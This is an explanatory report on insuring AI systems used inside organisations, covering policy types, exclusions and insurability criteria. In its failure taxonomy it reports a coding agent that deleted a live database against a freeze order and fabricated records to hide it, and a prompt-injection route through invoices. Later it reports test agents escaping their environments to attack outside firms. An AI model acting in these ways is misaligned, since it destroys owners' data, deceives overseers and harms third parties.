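# How insurers can price risks from AI systems deployed inside organisations

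## Insurance basics and what counts as an internal AI deployment

Insurance is a contract in which a company pays a known sum now so that someone else bears an uncertain loss later. Companies insure buildings against fire, vehicles against collisions and computer systems against break-ins. The carrier, the insurance company that issues the policy and pays claims, usually sets its price from long records of past losses. AI systems are a newer source of loss, and banks, hospitals and law firms now run them inside their own operations. Some only draft or summarise text. Others are AI agents, which take a goal in plain language, plan, and act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. An agent can send a message, change a database or move money, and someone has to pay for its mistakes. To price this risk, a carrier needs facts about the particular system, such as what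 it is allowed to do, who checks it, what records it leaves and how much work it handles.

### One policy, from buyer to reinsurer

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to make 200,000 supplier payments a year. The finance director worries that the agent will send a large sum to the wrong account, and wants cover. The company has to decide how much loss it could absorb itself, how much cover to look for, and how much to reveal about the agent.

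It then goes to a broker, who presents the buyer's risk to carriers and negotiates terms. The broker decides which carriers to approach and how to describe the agent to them. Brokers work for the buyer, but the carrier pays their commission, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. A broker's income therefore depends on a sale.

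An underwriter at the carrier decides whether to insure the risk, on what terms and at what price. This work is called underwriting, and carriers do it differently. Lloyd's of London, for example, is a market in which investors form syndicates, and each syndicate acts as a carrier. According to Lloyd's *How the market works*, every syndicate sets its own appetite for risk and arranges its own reinsurance. One syndicate may therefore decline to insure the payment agent while another offers a quote.

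Few carriers employ people who can assess an AI system, and some delegate the job to a managing general agent, a specialist firm that selects and prices risks on the carrier's behalf. Lloyd's calls such a firm a coverholder. Under a written contract, it can underwrite risks, issue policies and manage claims (Lloyd's, *Coverholders*), while the syndicate supplies the capital. The people who inspect the payment agent may therefore work for a different firm from the one that pays if the system fails. One example is Armilla, a Canadian company. Lloyd's promotional profile *Armilla AI* describes it as the first managing general agent to deal only in AI liability insurance, and says it bases its underwriting on its own evaluations of models.

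The last party is the reinsurer, which insures carriers against part of their losses. It may take a fixed share of the carrier's premiums and losses, or it may pay only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. A reinsurer that covers a single policy can study the payment agent and negotiate terms. More often, a reinsurer covers a whole class of policies at once, so it judges the carrier's rules for choosing customers and may never learn about the company using the agent. When that company reports a loss, the carrier pays the company, and the reinsurer pays the carrier its part.

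### The words behind a price

The premium is the price of the policy. It is based mainly on the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost of claims. An actuary calculates this by multiplying how often losses happen by their average cost. If a delivery van has an accident once every 20 years on average, and an accident costs $8,000, the expected loss is $400 per van per year, or $20,000 a year for a firm with 50 vans. To this the insurer adds its expenses, taxes, a margin for contingencies and its profit.

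The 50 vans are the exposure, which is the quantity of insured activity to which the loss rate applies. The NAIC's glossary defines the word more loosely, as any risk of possible loss, but a carrier needs something it can count for the calculation. For the payment agent, it could count the number of payments or the total amount paid.

In an insurance contract, the deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays $250,000 of a $300,000 loss. If the loss is $3 million, the insurer pays at most $1 million and the policyholder pays the rest.

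The price of insurance also affects who buys it, and being insured affects how buyers behave. Suppose ten careful companies each have an expected annual loss of $10,000, ten careless ones each have an expected annual loss of $50,000, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges all twenty a little over $30,000 a year. The careful companies see that they are overpaying and leave. The insurer is left with ten policies that each have an expected cost of $50,000 a year, well above what it charges. Economists call this pattern, in which safer buyers leave and riskier ones stay, adverse selection. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect it to be a serious problem for AI agents unless insurers act against it, because buyers know far more about their own safeguards than insurers do. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence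 Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and certification and so gains if insurers conclude that AI needs specialist inspection. His co-authors include people at insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers, though not all of them endorse every claim.

Moral hazard is the tendency of policyholders to take less care because someone else pays for their losses. A company that expects its insurer to cover payments misdirected by an AI agent may stop paying a clerk to check the agent's work. A deductible is one defence, because the company still pays part of every loss.

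### What "internal" means

Researchers who study AI regulation use "internal deployment" in a narrow sense. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses nearly the same definition in examining whether the European Union's AI law covers internal deployment. Both papers refer to a few developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, that use their own models in their own research before or instead of releasing them.

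Insurers deal with a much larger group, the ordinary companies that buy and use a model or a finished agent. For insurers, an internal deployment is any AI system that an organisation uses in its own work, whoever built it and whether or not its errors affect outsiders.

One of Kwon and Casper's observations also applies to this wider group. A product on the open market produces public evidence, such as user complaints, outside research and press coverage. Internal use produces almost none, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Unlike the regulators Kwon and Casper discuss, an underwriter can decline to quote until the company opens its records.

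Internal deployments vary widely in risk. A document summariser with read-only access is at the low end, because its errors do no harm until a person relies on them. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, calls this information risk. A coding agent with access to live systems carries what Zhu calls action risk, because its own actions can cause a loss. So does an agent that pays invoices, because it can send money out of the company by mistake. Zhu adds that the same model may be a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a much larger one inside a payment system. An underwriter can therefore learn little about the risk from the choice of model alone.

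The word "autonomy" tends to blur two properties that IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, keeps apart. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do: which systems it can reach, and whether it can only read from them or also write to them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to pursue its goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement:

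- A person reviews and approves every action.
- A person works alongside the agent and approves significant steps, such as making a payment.
- A person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.
- Nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the agent's actions afterwards.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how companies were using AI agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It analyses about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and finance for no more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but they come from a single seller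 of models, which used its own model to classify the calls, and they are already old for a technology that changes so quickly.

Anthropic also found that people rely less on manual approval as they gain experience with Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it. The level of approval a company reports on its insurance application may therefore no longer apply six months later.

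### Whose loss it is

A first-party loss falls on the policyholder's own data, money or operations. Third-party liability arises when the policyholder harms someone else, who then claims against it. Cyber insurance already divides cover this way. *Cyber Insurance*, a guide for businesses from the US Federal Trade Commission, lists data recovery, lost income, fraud and forensic work under first-party cover, and lawsuits, settlements and payments to affected consumers under third-party cover.

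An internal AI system can cause third-party as well as first-party losses, even though no outsider uses it. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, James Li, an actuary at the US insurer Amerisure, describes a hypothetical internal agent that writes on behalf of a claims adjuster. The agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant, who then has a claim against the company. The company cannot argue that the software acted by itself because, as Li explains, the law treats agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners.

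All three of the deployments described earlier can produce losses of both kinds, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Deployment | What it can change | First-party loss | Third-party liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only document summariser | Nothing directly | A summary omits a penalty clause, and the company signs a costly contract | A summary omits a confidentiality term, and the company breaches it |
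| Coding agent with access to live systems | Code, databases, settings | The agent deletes a database, and work stops for a day | The agent exposes customer records, and customers sue |
| Invoice-paying agent | Account balances, payment records | The agent pays a fraudster | The agent sends one supplier's bank details to another |

A company's existing policies may not pay for these losses, because some insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove such losses from cover.

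### How agents fail

Trout and colleagues sort the failures of AI agents into four types. A reliability failure is inconsistent or fragile performance on a task the agent normally handles. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's customer chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour. An alignment failure occurs when an agent pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, through misunderstanding or deceptive behaviour. For example, a coding agent from the software company Replit was told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a live database and then fabricated about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

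Security failures occur when attackers exploit the openings created by an agent's tools and permissions. The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal AI platform, Lilli, with more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in it and within two hours could read and alter its database, including the standing instructions that governed the AI. Multi-agent failures occur when agents interact in ways nobody planned. In one experiment, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. The evidence for multi-agent failures is weaker than for the other types because it comes from a laboratory and nobody lost money.

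Trout and colleagues leave out a possible fifth type, tasks that an agent cannot do, reasoning that companies do not deploy agents for such tasks. That seems generous, because a company may well discover what its agent cannot do only after deploying it.

In practice, these types of failure overlap. Suppose a fraudster hides text in an invoice that instructs the payment agent to use a new bank account. This is prompt injection, which exploits a security weakness, but the result looks like an alignment failure because the agent pursues a goal its owner never gave it. Other failures would need no attacker. The agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier's name is spelled two ways. If told to clear a backlog by Friday, it might mark disputed invoices as approved. And if one agent matches invoices to orders while another releases the money, each may rely on the other to catch errors.

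### The payment agent in two versions

The company with 200,000 supplier payments a year makes about 800 each working day. Having people closely check each one would use up much of the labour that the agent was meant to save. IMDA also regards continuous human oversight of all agent work as impractical at scale. The company therefore has to choose which actions to restrict and what to record.

In the controlled version, the agent has one defined task and only the permissions it needs. The company caps the agent's payments. Large payments need a second approval, which corresponds to IMDA's third level of involvement. The system logs every action as part of a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and actions during a task. An outsider can use the trace to confirm that the cap and the approvals work as the company describes. The cap limits the size of any single mistake,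 but not the total loss if the agent repeats a small mistake several hundred times before anyone notices.

In the opaque version, the agent has broad access to the company's accounts, people check few of its actions, and its logs are incomplete. After a loss, the company may know that money left an account but not which document or instruction led the agent to send it. Running the agent again may not settle the question because, as Li notes, the same input can lead to a different action. Even IMDA's loosest level, in which someone audits the agent afterwards, requires better records than these.

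The opaque company is not necessarily the worse risk. Its agent may be excellent, and its staff may catch errors through habits that aren't logged, but a carrier cannot confirm either. Wide autonomy and poor evidence are separate faults, and a real company may have only one of them, since an agent with broad powers can keep a complete trace and an agent with a single narrow task can leave none. Both companies have the same exposure of 200,000 payments, so a carrier that multiplied that number by one standard loss rate would charge them the same premium.

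## Where losses from internal AI fall in today's policies

A company that pays its suppliers through an AI agent almost certainly already has several insurance policies that never mention AI, and some of them may still cover losses when the agent fails. Silent coverage is cover for AI losses that a policy gives without naming AI and usually without charging for it. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, they worried that they would have to pay for hacking under policies written for other perils. Lloyd's then required property reinsurance contracts to include or exclude cyber losses expressly by 2020, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Insurers are now splitting over AI in the same way. Some sell affirmative coverage, which names AI losses explicitly, and others add exclusions.

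Six kinds of policy matter for internal AI:

- Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, attacks on computer systems and the interruption that follows.
- Crime insurance pays for theft and fraud, including some frauds in which a criminal tricks an employee into sending money.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance (technology E&O) pays when a customer claims that the company's technology product or service failed.
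- Professional liability insurance pays when a client claims to have lost money through negligent advice or work.
- General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone, damages their physical property, or commits certain other wrongs such as defamation.
- Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) pays for claims over how the company's leaders ran it or what they told investors.

Chubb, a large insurer, warns in its guide for risk managers that one AI incident may trigger several of these policies or none of them.

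### Four losses, six policies

In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production databases in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the newest surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The agent had used a credential with too many permissions, and no outsider had attacked the company.

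Cover under cyber insurance, the obvious policy to try, often depends on defined terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", according to *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The actions of an agent that has valid credentials and permission to be in the system may not meet either definition. A clause that covers network interruption whatever its cause would serve the company better. Crime insurance does not help, since nobody stole anything, and the liability policies pay only if someone else makes a claim. The seller of the model is unlikely to make up the difference. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

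The false invoice is a problem for crime insurance, which is meant to cover cases where a fraudster deceives an employee, such as a clerk who pays an invoice with a new bank account on it. If the agent pays the invoice instead, the fraudster may not have deceived any human. In the blog post *AI Cyber Insurance*, the engineer Pan (2026) imagines a carrier refusing claims for an agent's mistakes on this ground, because the policy covers "social engineering of an employee". The company could reply that the agent was doing an employee's job. James Li's point that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner does not settle the dispute, because it makes the company liable to others without making the agent an employee.

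Some cyber insurers have extended their fraud cover to deepfakes that deceive people, but here the AI agent is deceived. If the invoice contained a prompt injection, the company could also claim under its cyber policy, but Leung and colleagues give this as an example of contested wording, because such an attack may not count as unauthorised access to a computer system. If the agent pays a genuine invoice twice, probably neither policy would pay, because there is no fraudster or intruder.

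A leak of client data is more likely to be covered, because a data breach is a standard cyber event however it happens. Morgan Lewis expects existing cyber cover to apply in at least some such cases. Coverage also depends on the policy's age. In a discussion published by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, David Anderson notes that insurers wrote older cyber policies with break-ins and malware in mind, while a chatbot can reveal private data in response to a clever prompt. Newer policies sometimes define the insured computer system to include AI platforms and outside AI services.

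In the last of the four losses, an employee asks an internal AI system a question and passes the wrong answer to a client, who loses money. Professional liability insurance covers negligent advice, and under a policy that doesn't mention AI, the source of the mistake has no obvious bearing on coverage. This may be the strongest silent coverage of the four, but some carriers are already removing it. Leung and colleagues list exclusions for AI-generated specifications, code and drawings in policies for architects and engineers, effective from January 2026.

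The table shows where each loss is likely to fall before any AI exclusion is applied. Policy wordings vary, so the answer could differ for a real policy.

| Policy | Deleted database | False invoice | Leaked client data | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Disputed: no intruder | Disputed, if the invoice hid instructions | Likely, especially under newer wording | Unlikely |
| Crime | No: nobody stole anything | Disputed: no human deceived | No | No |
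| Technology E&O | Only if technology customers claim | Only if it was a customer's money | Possible, if a technology service leaked it | Possible, if part of a technology service |
| Professional liability | Only if clients claim | Only if it was a client's money | Possible | Likely |
| General liability | Unlikely: data is not physical property | No | Possible, as a privacy injury | Only if someone is hurt or property damaged |
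| D&O | Only if investors sue over oversight | Same | Same | Same |

Cover also depends less on what the technology did than on how the claimant frames the legal claim. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick calls this classification risk. Biased output from a hiring tool may lead to an employment claim, while a fault in the same software may lead to a technology claim. As carriers narrow each policy separately, a loss can end up covered by none of them.

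### The ISO endorsements of January 2026

Many US general liability policies are based on standard forms written by ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Three optional AI exclusions from ISO took effect in January 2026. Each is an endorsement, a clause that an insurer can attach to a standard policy to change its cover.

- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. That last category includes defamation and some copyright and privacy claims.
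- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage.

All three exclusions use the same definition of generative AI, which the US agents' association Big "I" reproduces in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It covers a "machine-based learning system or model", trained on data, that can "create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. An agent built on a language model plainly fits. The word "responses" might also cover simpler systems. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a miscalibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective products. If that system only marks each part as good or bad, lawyers could dispute whether it creates a response.

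The phrase "arising out of" requires only a causal connection to AI, which need not be the direct or only cause of the loss, according to two lawyers at the firm Pillsbury cited in MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*. The article also gives an example from the broker Gallagher, in which an engineer uses AI to help with a drawing, an employee reviews and approves it, and the structure later fails. The carrier can still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. Human review may therefore do nothing to preserve a company's cover, even though a careful company would offer it as evidence of control.

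Courts may not accept such a wide reading. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, a law firm's advice to policyholders, points out that established rules require exclusions to be clearly worded and favour coverage when the wording is unclear. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that there was no leading case yet on how courts will interpret AI exclusions.

For most internal systems, the ISO endorsements matter less than the publicity suggests. They remove general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A deleted database, a misdirected payment or bad financial advice usually causes none of these, so the policy would not have paid anyway. Leaked client data is a partial exception because it may lead to a privacy claim.

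The endorsements matter more where internal AI affects physical safety. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes an example from a paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI. A company uses AI to investigate workplace accidents and choose the remedy, and an incorrect output contributes to a worker's injury. Under CG 40 47, the carrier may refuse the claim. Haven sells an AI tool for such investigations, but the example follows from the endorsement's wording.

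The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, which threatens purely financial cover more than the ISO forms do. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone might trigger it. Its definition of AI, which Jones Day reprints, covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That includes ordinary forecasting software as well as language models. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies when the policyholder fails to spot AI content that someone else made. An accountant who passes on an internal system's wrong answer would probably lose cover under this exclusion, but not under any of the ISO forms.

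### How far the exclusions have spread

In the United States, insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damages. CSIS adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* notes that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

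Insuraviews, which sells data on these filings, found a much lower approval rate of just over 41% in early 2026, and a rejection rate below 1%. The two approval rates may be compatible if many filings were still waiting for a decision. When regulators did object, they cited overly broad language, missing definitions and conflicts with state AI laws, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026). Seven insurers made over 60% of the filings.

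In the most recent count, Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. Rosanes (2026) reports the count in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* and adds that no admitted product (one from a state-licensed carrier using filed forms) replaces the lost cover.

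These numbers don't show how many policies contain the exclusion. A carrier that files one form in 40 states can create 40 records, and it can have a form in force without attaching it to any customer's policy. Big "I" calls such filings a "back-pocket tool". AIG filed an exclusion but has no current plans to apply it, according to CSIS. The title of Rosanes's ISO article says the exclusion is on thousands of policies. That may be true, but the filing count cannot establish it. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of carriers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, an AI insurer that sells a replacement for the cover they remove.

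### A map of the market

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to map which AI losses insurers say they cover. They listed 55 threats, from hallucination (a model presenting false information as fact) to hijacked agents. They compared these with 26 insurance items: 14 products that name AI, six older kinds of policy, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find and check sources. They discussed their disagreements and used the more conservative code for any combination still in doubt.

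As of May 2026, they coded 243 combinations as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. The other 969 had no bearing on each other or too little public evidence. The authors then grouped the threats into four tiers:

1. Affirmatively insured threats include hallucination, copyright infringement, disclosure of sensitive information, and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real data departs from the training data.
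2. Silent threats include employees' use of AI tools that the company has not approved.
3. Actively excluded threats are ones that some carriers have chosen to refuse, although others may insure them. Berkley's exclusion for D&O and errors and omissions policies catches 39 of the 55 threats. The ISO forms catch only three, because the coders read them narrowly, and the authors expect their practical reach to be wider.
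4. Three threats lie outside conventional private insurance. They are deliberate false claims about a company's AI, the failure of a model that many companies share, and a dangerous combination of agent permissions known as the "lethal trifecta".

An agent has the lethal trifecta if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then use prompt injection to make it send the data out. The invoice agent could easily have all three, since it holds suppliers' bank details, reads documents from strangers and might email suppliers. None of the 26 items expressly covers or excludes the combination. Leung and colleagues want companies to remove one of the three permissions before they look to insurance.

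The study codes public statements rather than contracts. If a product page names hallucination, the coders count hallucination as affirmatively covered, even though the policy may contain conditions that defeat a claim. The study therefore treats its affirmative count as an upper bound. Affirmative codes make up 52.7% of the 461 combinations with any visible position, but that share also reflects the choice of items, since 14 of the 26 items exist to cover AI.

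An earlier map shows much less cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted it from the broker Aon's analysis of 14 AI risks across eight ordinary kinds of corporate policy. CSIS reports that 90 of the 112 combinations of risk and policy were marked as excluded. The map leaves out specialist AI products, which account for most of the affirmative cover in Leung and colleagues' study.

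Neither map measures whether insurers cover the losses companies actually suffer. A companion study to Leung and colleagues' paper compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, and only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

### What affirmative products cover

The main products differ in whom they protect and what they cover. The table draws on Leung and colleagues' catalogue, with details from CSIS and Big "I".

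| Product | Publicly described cover | Limit or status |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Backs a performance guarantee that a company gives its own customers | Operating since 2018 |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | Launched April 2025; limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | Liability for agents' hallucinations, copyright infringement and data leaks; tied to AIUC's own audit standard | $50 million; public launch July 2025 |
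| Testudo | Liability for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and data disclosure from generative AI | Began underwriting January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Launched March 2026 |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover added to seven existing product lines | June 2026 |

Most of these are liability products. They fit the leaked data and the bad advice, but poorly fit the deleted database and the false invoice, which are mainly first-party losses. The aiSure guarantee could help a company with an internal system, but only if the seller has bought the cover and offered the guarantee.

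Testudo aims its insurance at companies that use other firms' generative AI, including to automate internal tasks. Big "I" reports that Testudo will not insure developers and vendors that adapt a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude) into a specific application. A company that built its own payment agent might have to show that it is not in that group.

The limits are low for a large company. According to CSIS, the highest limits in the specialist market are $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. AI cover inside a cyber policy may have a sub-limit, which is a lower cap for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber programme that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

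### Cyber policies after the 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that agents had left controlled tests and attacked outside companies. The incidents caused no reported damage, according to a Reuters article in the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026), but they exposed problems with the wording of cyber policies. Rosanes (2026) notes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that the victim's policy may require a human attacker. The policy of the company that ran the agents may not cover harm that its own AI does to others.

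Carrier Management reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing and adapting the language of their cyber policies. Most of the changes so far explain how existing cover applies to AI. QBE says its cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Ryan Kratz, who runs MSIG's North American cyber business, expects carriers to keep revising their wording as AI becomes able to attack systems autonomously.

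Beazley went further in September 2026, issuing three endorsements. The first deals with attackers' use of AI but leaves questions open about the client's own systems, according to *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026). The other two followed a week later. One covers allegations that the company's use of AI broke regulations, and the other covers income lost when the company has to shut an AI system down (Business Quarter, 2026, *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures*). *Beazley launches cover for AI shutdowns, regulatory penalties* (Recamara, 2026) describes the shutdowns as voluntary, so the cover could help a company that discovers its payment agent misbehaving and switches it off. However, neither of the later endorsements, as reported, covers the money the agent has already sent.

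The same carriers, QBE and Beazley, have also drafted tighter limits on some AI claims, Life Insurance International reported in April 2026, citing the Financial Times. QBE's draft included a sub-limit for losses caused by criminals who hijack a company's language model to avoid paying for their own use. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some insurers may also treat an agent's costly decision as a non-cyber event if the agent worked as designed. That would exclude from cyber cover many of the ordinary mistakes an internal agent can make without any security failure.

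### Whether exclusions help

The case for exclusions is that insurers should not bear risks they never priced. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks (quoted by CSIS). Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that many insurers do not know they could face some AI-related claims. While policies don't mention AI, companies that use little of it help pay for those that use a lot. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, argues in Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. An exclusion also gives the buyer a reason to ask for affirmative cover, which an insurer then has to price.

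The case against AI exclusions is that carriers are removing cover faster than they are replacing it. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS goes further and argues that being unable to insure an activity effectively prohibits it for many businesses. That seems too strong for internal AI, because companies run many uninsured risks, and a firm can keep using an AI payment agent as long as it can absorb the losses. The argument is stronger for small companies and for those whose clients insist on proof of insurance.

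A blanket exclusion also applies however well a company controls its AI, so a company with a controlled payment agent loses the same cover as one with an opaque agent. The Insuraviews presenters expect AI exclusions to split into two kinds over 2026 and 2027: blanket ones, and ones that restore cover for AI use that the company has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Under the second kind, a company could keep cover for the controlled agent but not for the opaque one.

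## Whether internal AI risk meets the conditions for insurance

A blanket AI exclusion rules out cover for every AI system, whatever its risk, while an exclusion that restores cover for audited systems implies that some are insurable. Insurers' standard test of insurability comes from *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. It sets out nine conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers cover it. Researchers have since applied these conditions to terrorism, climate change and cyberattacks.

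### Berliner's nine criteria

Five of the criteria concern the losses themselves, two concern the market, and two concern society and the law. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, a study of insurance for people on low incomes, list what each one requires. With Berliner's own version of the fourth, they are:

1. Losses must be random. They should happen by chance and independently of one another, with a probability that the carrier can estimate.
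2. The maximum possible loss must be manageable, so that the worst single event does not bankrupt the carrier.
3. The average loss must be moderate.
4. Losses must be frequent enough for the carrier to learn how often they happen.
5. Information asymmetry must not be excessive. The buyer always knows more than the carrier, but the gap should not be so wide that adverse selection or moral hazard ruins the business.
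6. The premium must cover the carrier's costs and still be affordable.
7. Cover limits must be acceptable, which means that the policy pays enough to be worth buying.
8. The insurance must be consistent with public policy. It should not give anyone a reason to commit a crime, for example.
9. The law must allow the cover and be reasonably stable.

Pooling reduces a carrier's risk relative to its expected losses when those losses are independent. Suppose each policy has a 2% chance per year of a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $10,000, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is seven times as much, at $70,000. A carrier with 10,000 such policies expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of that total is only $7 million, or 7% of it. If one cause triggers a loss on every policy in the same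 year, the standard deviation remains seven times the expected loss, however many policies the carrier sells. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, called the effect of pooling "relative risk reduction" and considered it the main reason that insurance can exist.

Some sources count eight criteria instead of nine. Leung and colleagues leave the legal criterion out of their list of Berliner's criteria, then merge the remaining eight into six for their own study. The fourth criterion also varies. Berliner wanted frequent losses, but Biener and Eling ask for a large pool of insured risks. They point out that frequent losses are expensive to insure, because the cost of handling claims can push the premium above the value of the cover. A company whose payment agent makes a $40 mistake every day should therefore pay for the mistakes itself.

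The number of criteria a risk fails is a poor measure of its insurability, because a single fault, such as missing data, can count against it several times. *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* notes that the nine criteria are "not all independent of one another". Insurability also depends on the carrier. Berliner wrote that a carrier sets its own limits of insurability when it decides its business policy. A large reinsurer can therefore accept a maximum loss that would ruin a small carrier.

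### The Geneva Association's assessment

In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the nine criteria to generative AI. They marked each criterion green for minimal challenges, yellow for some challenges, or red for a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models.

CSIS summarises the result in two incompatible ways. In its key judgements, maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry fail, and the other six criteria are at risk. Its detailed discussion, which reproduces the Association's table, rates three criteria red (failed), five yellow (under strain) and one green (largely met), with average loss among the reds instead of loss frequency. The detailed version is right, because the original report singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The green criterion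 is probably loss frequency, since the report forecasts enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

The red marks have several causes. Faulty AI-written code could disrupt many services at once, and an undetected failure in a hospital or bank could do harm for a long time. Regulatory fines and damaged reputations could make the average loss large. Insurers also struggle to verify how a business manages its AI.

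The yellow marks reflect milder problems. Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random. Premiums may be too high for small businesses, insurers hesitate to offer high coverage limits, and the law on copyright and liability is still changing. On public policy, Jia and colleagues point to harmful or biased content. In *Insights*, a magazine article on the same research, Eling, Jia and Wang add that insurance could enable reckless use of AI.

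The assessment's weakness is that it groups all uses of generative AI together, from medical diagnosis to deepfake fraud. The Geneva Association (2025) also surveyed 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance. The use of generative AI they reported most often was producing internal reports or summaries (51.5%), which has little in common with the disasters behind the red marks.

The evidence on average loss has the same weakness. CSIS lists four losses and claims, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for a settlement by Anthropic. It attributes them all to systems confidently generating false content, but at least two had other causes. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million because criminals used a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. There may be no useful average for AI losses as a whole, but a carrier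 that insures payment agents needs only the average for payment agents.

Jia and colleagues call their own evaluation "inherently subjective and open to interpretation". They find that traditional AI, meaning narrow systems that predict or classify, meets the criteria relatively well because it works within defined parameters. A company can give a generative system a narrow task too, which suggests that much of the difficulty in insuring AI comes from how a company uses the technology. The two kinds of system still aren't equivalent, since a language model that only pays invoices can follow an instruction hidden in one of them.

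### Three deployments against the criteria

The three internal deployments described earlier meet the conditions for insurance to different degrees. The table assumes the controlled version of the payment agent, and its last column lists what could fix each weakness.

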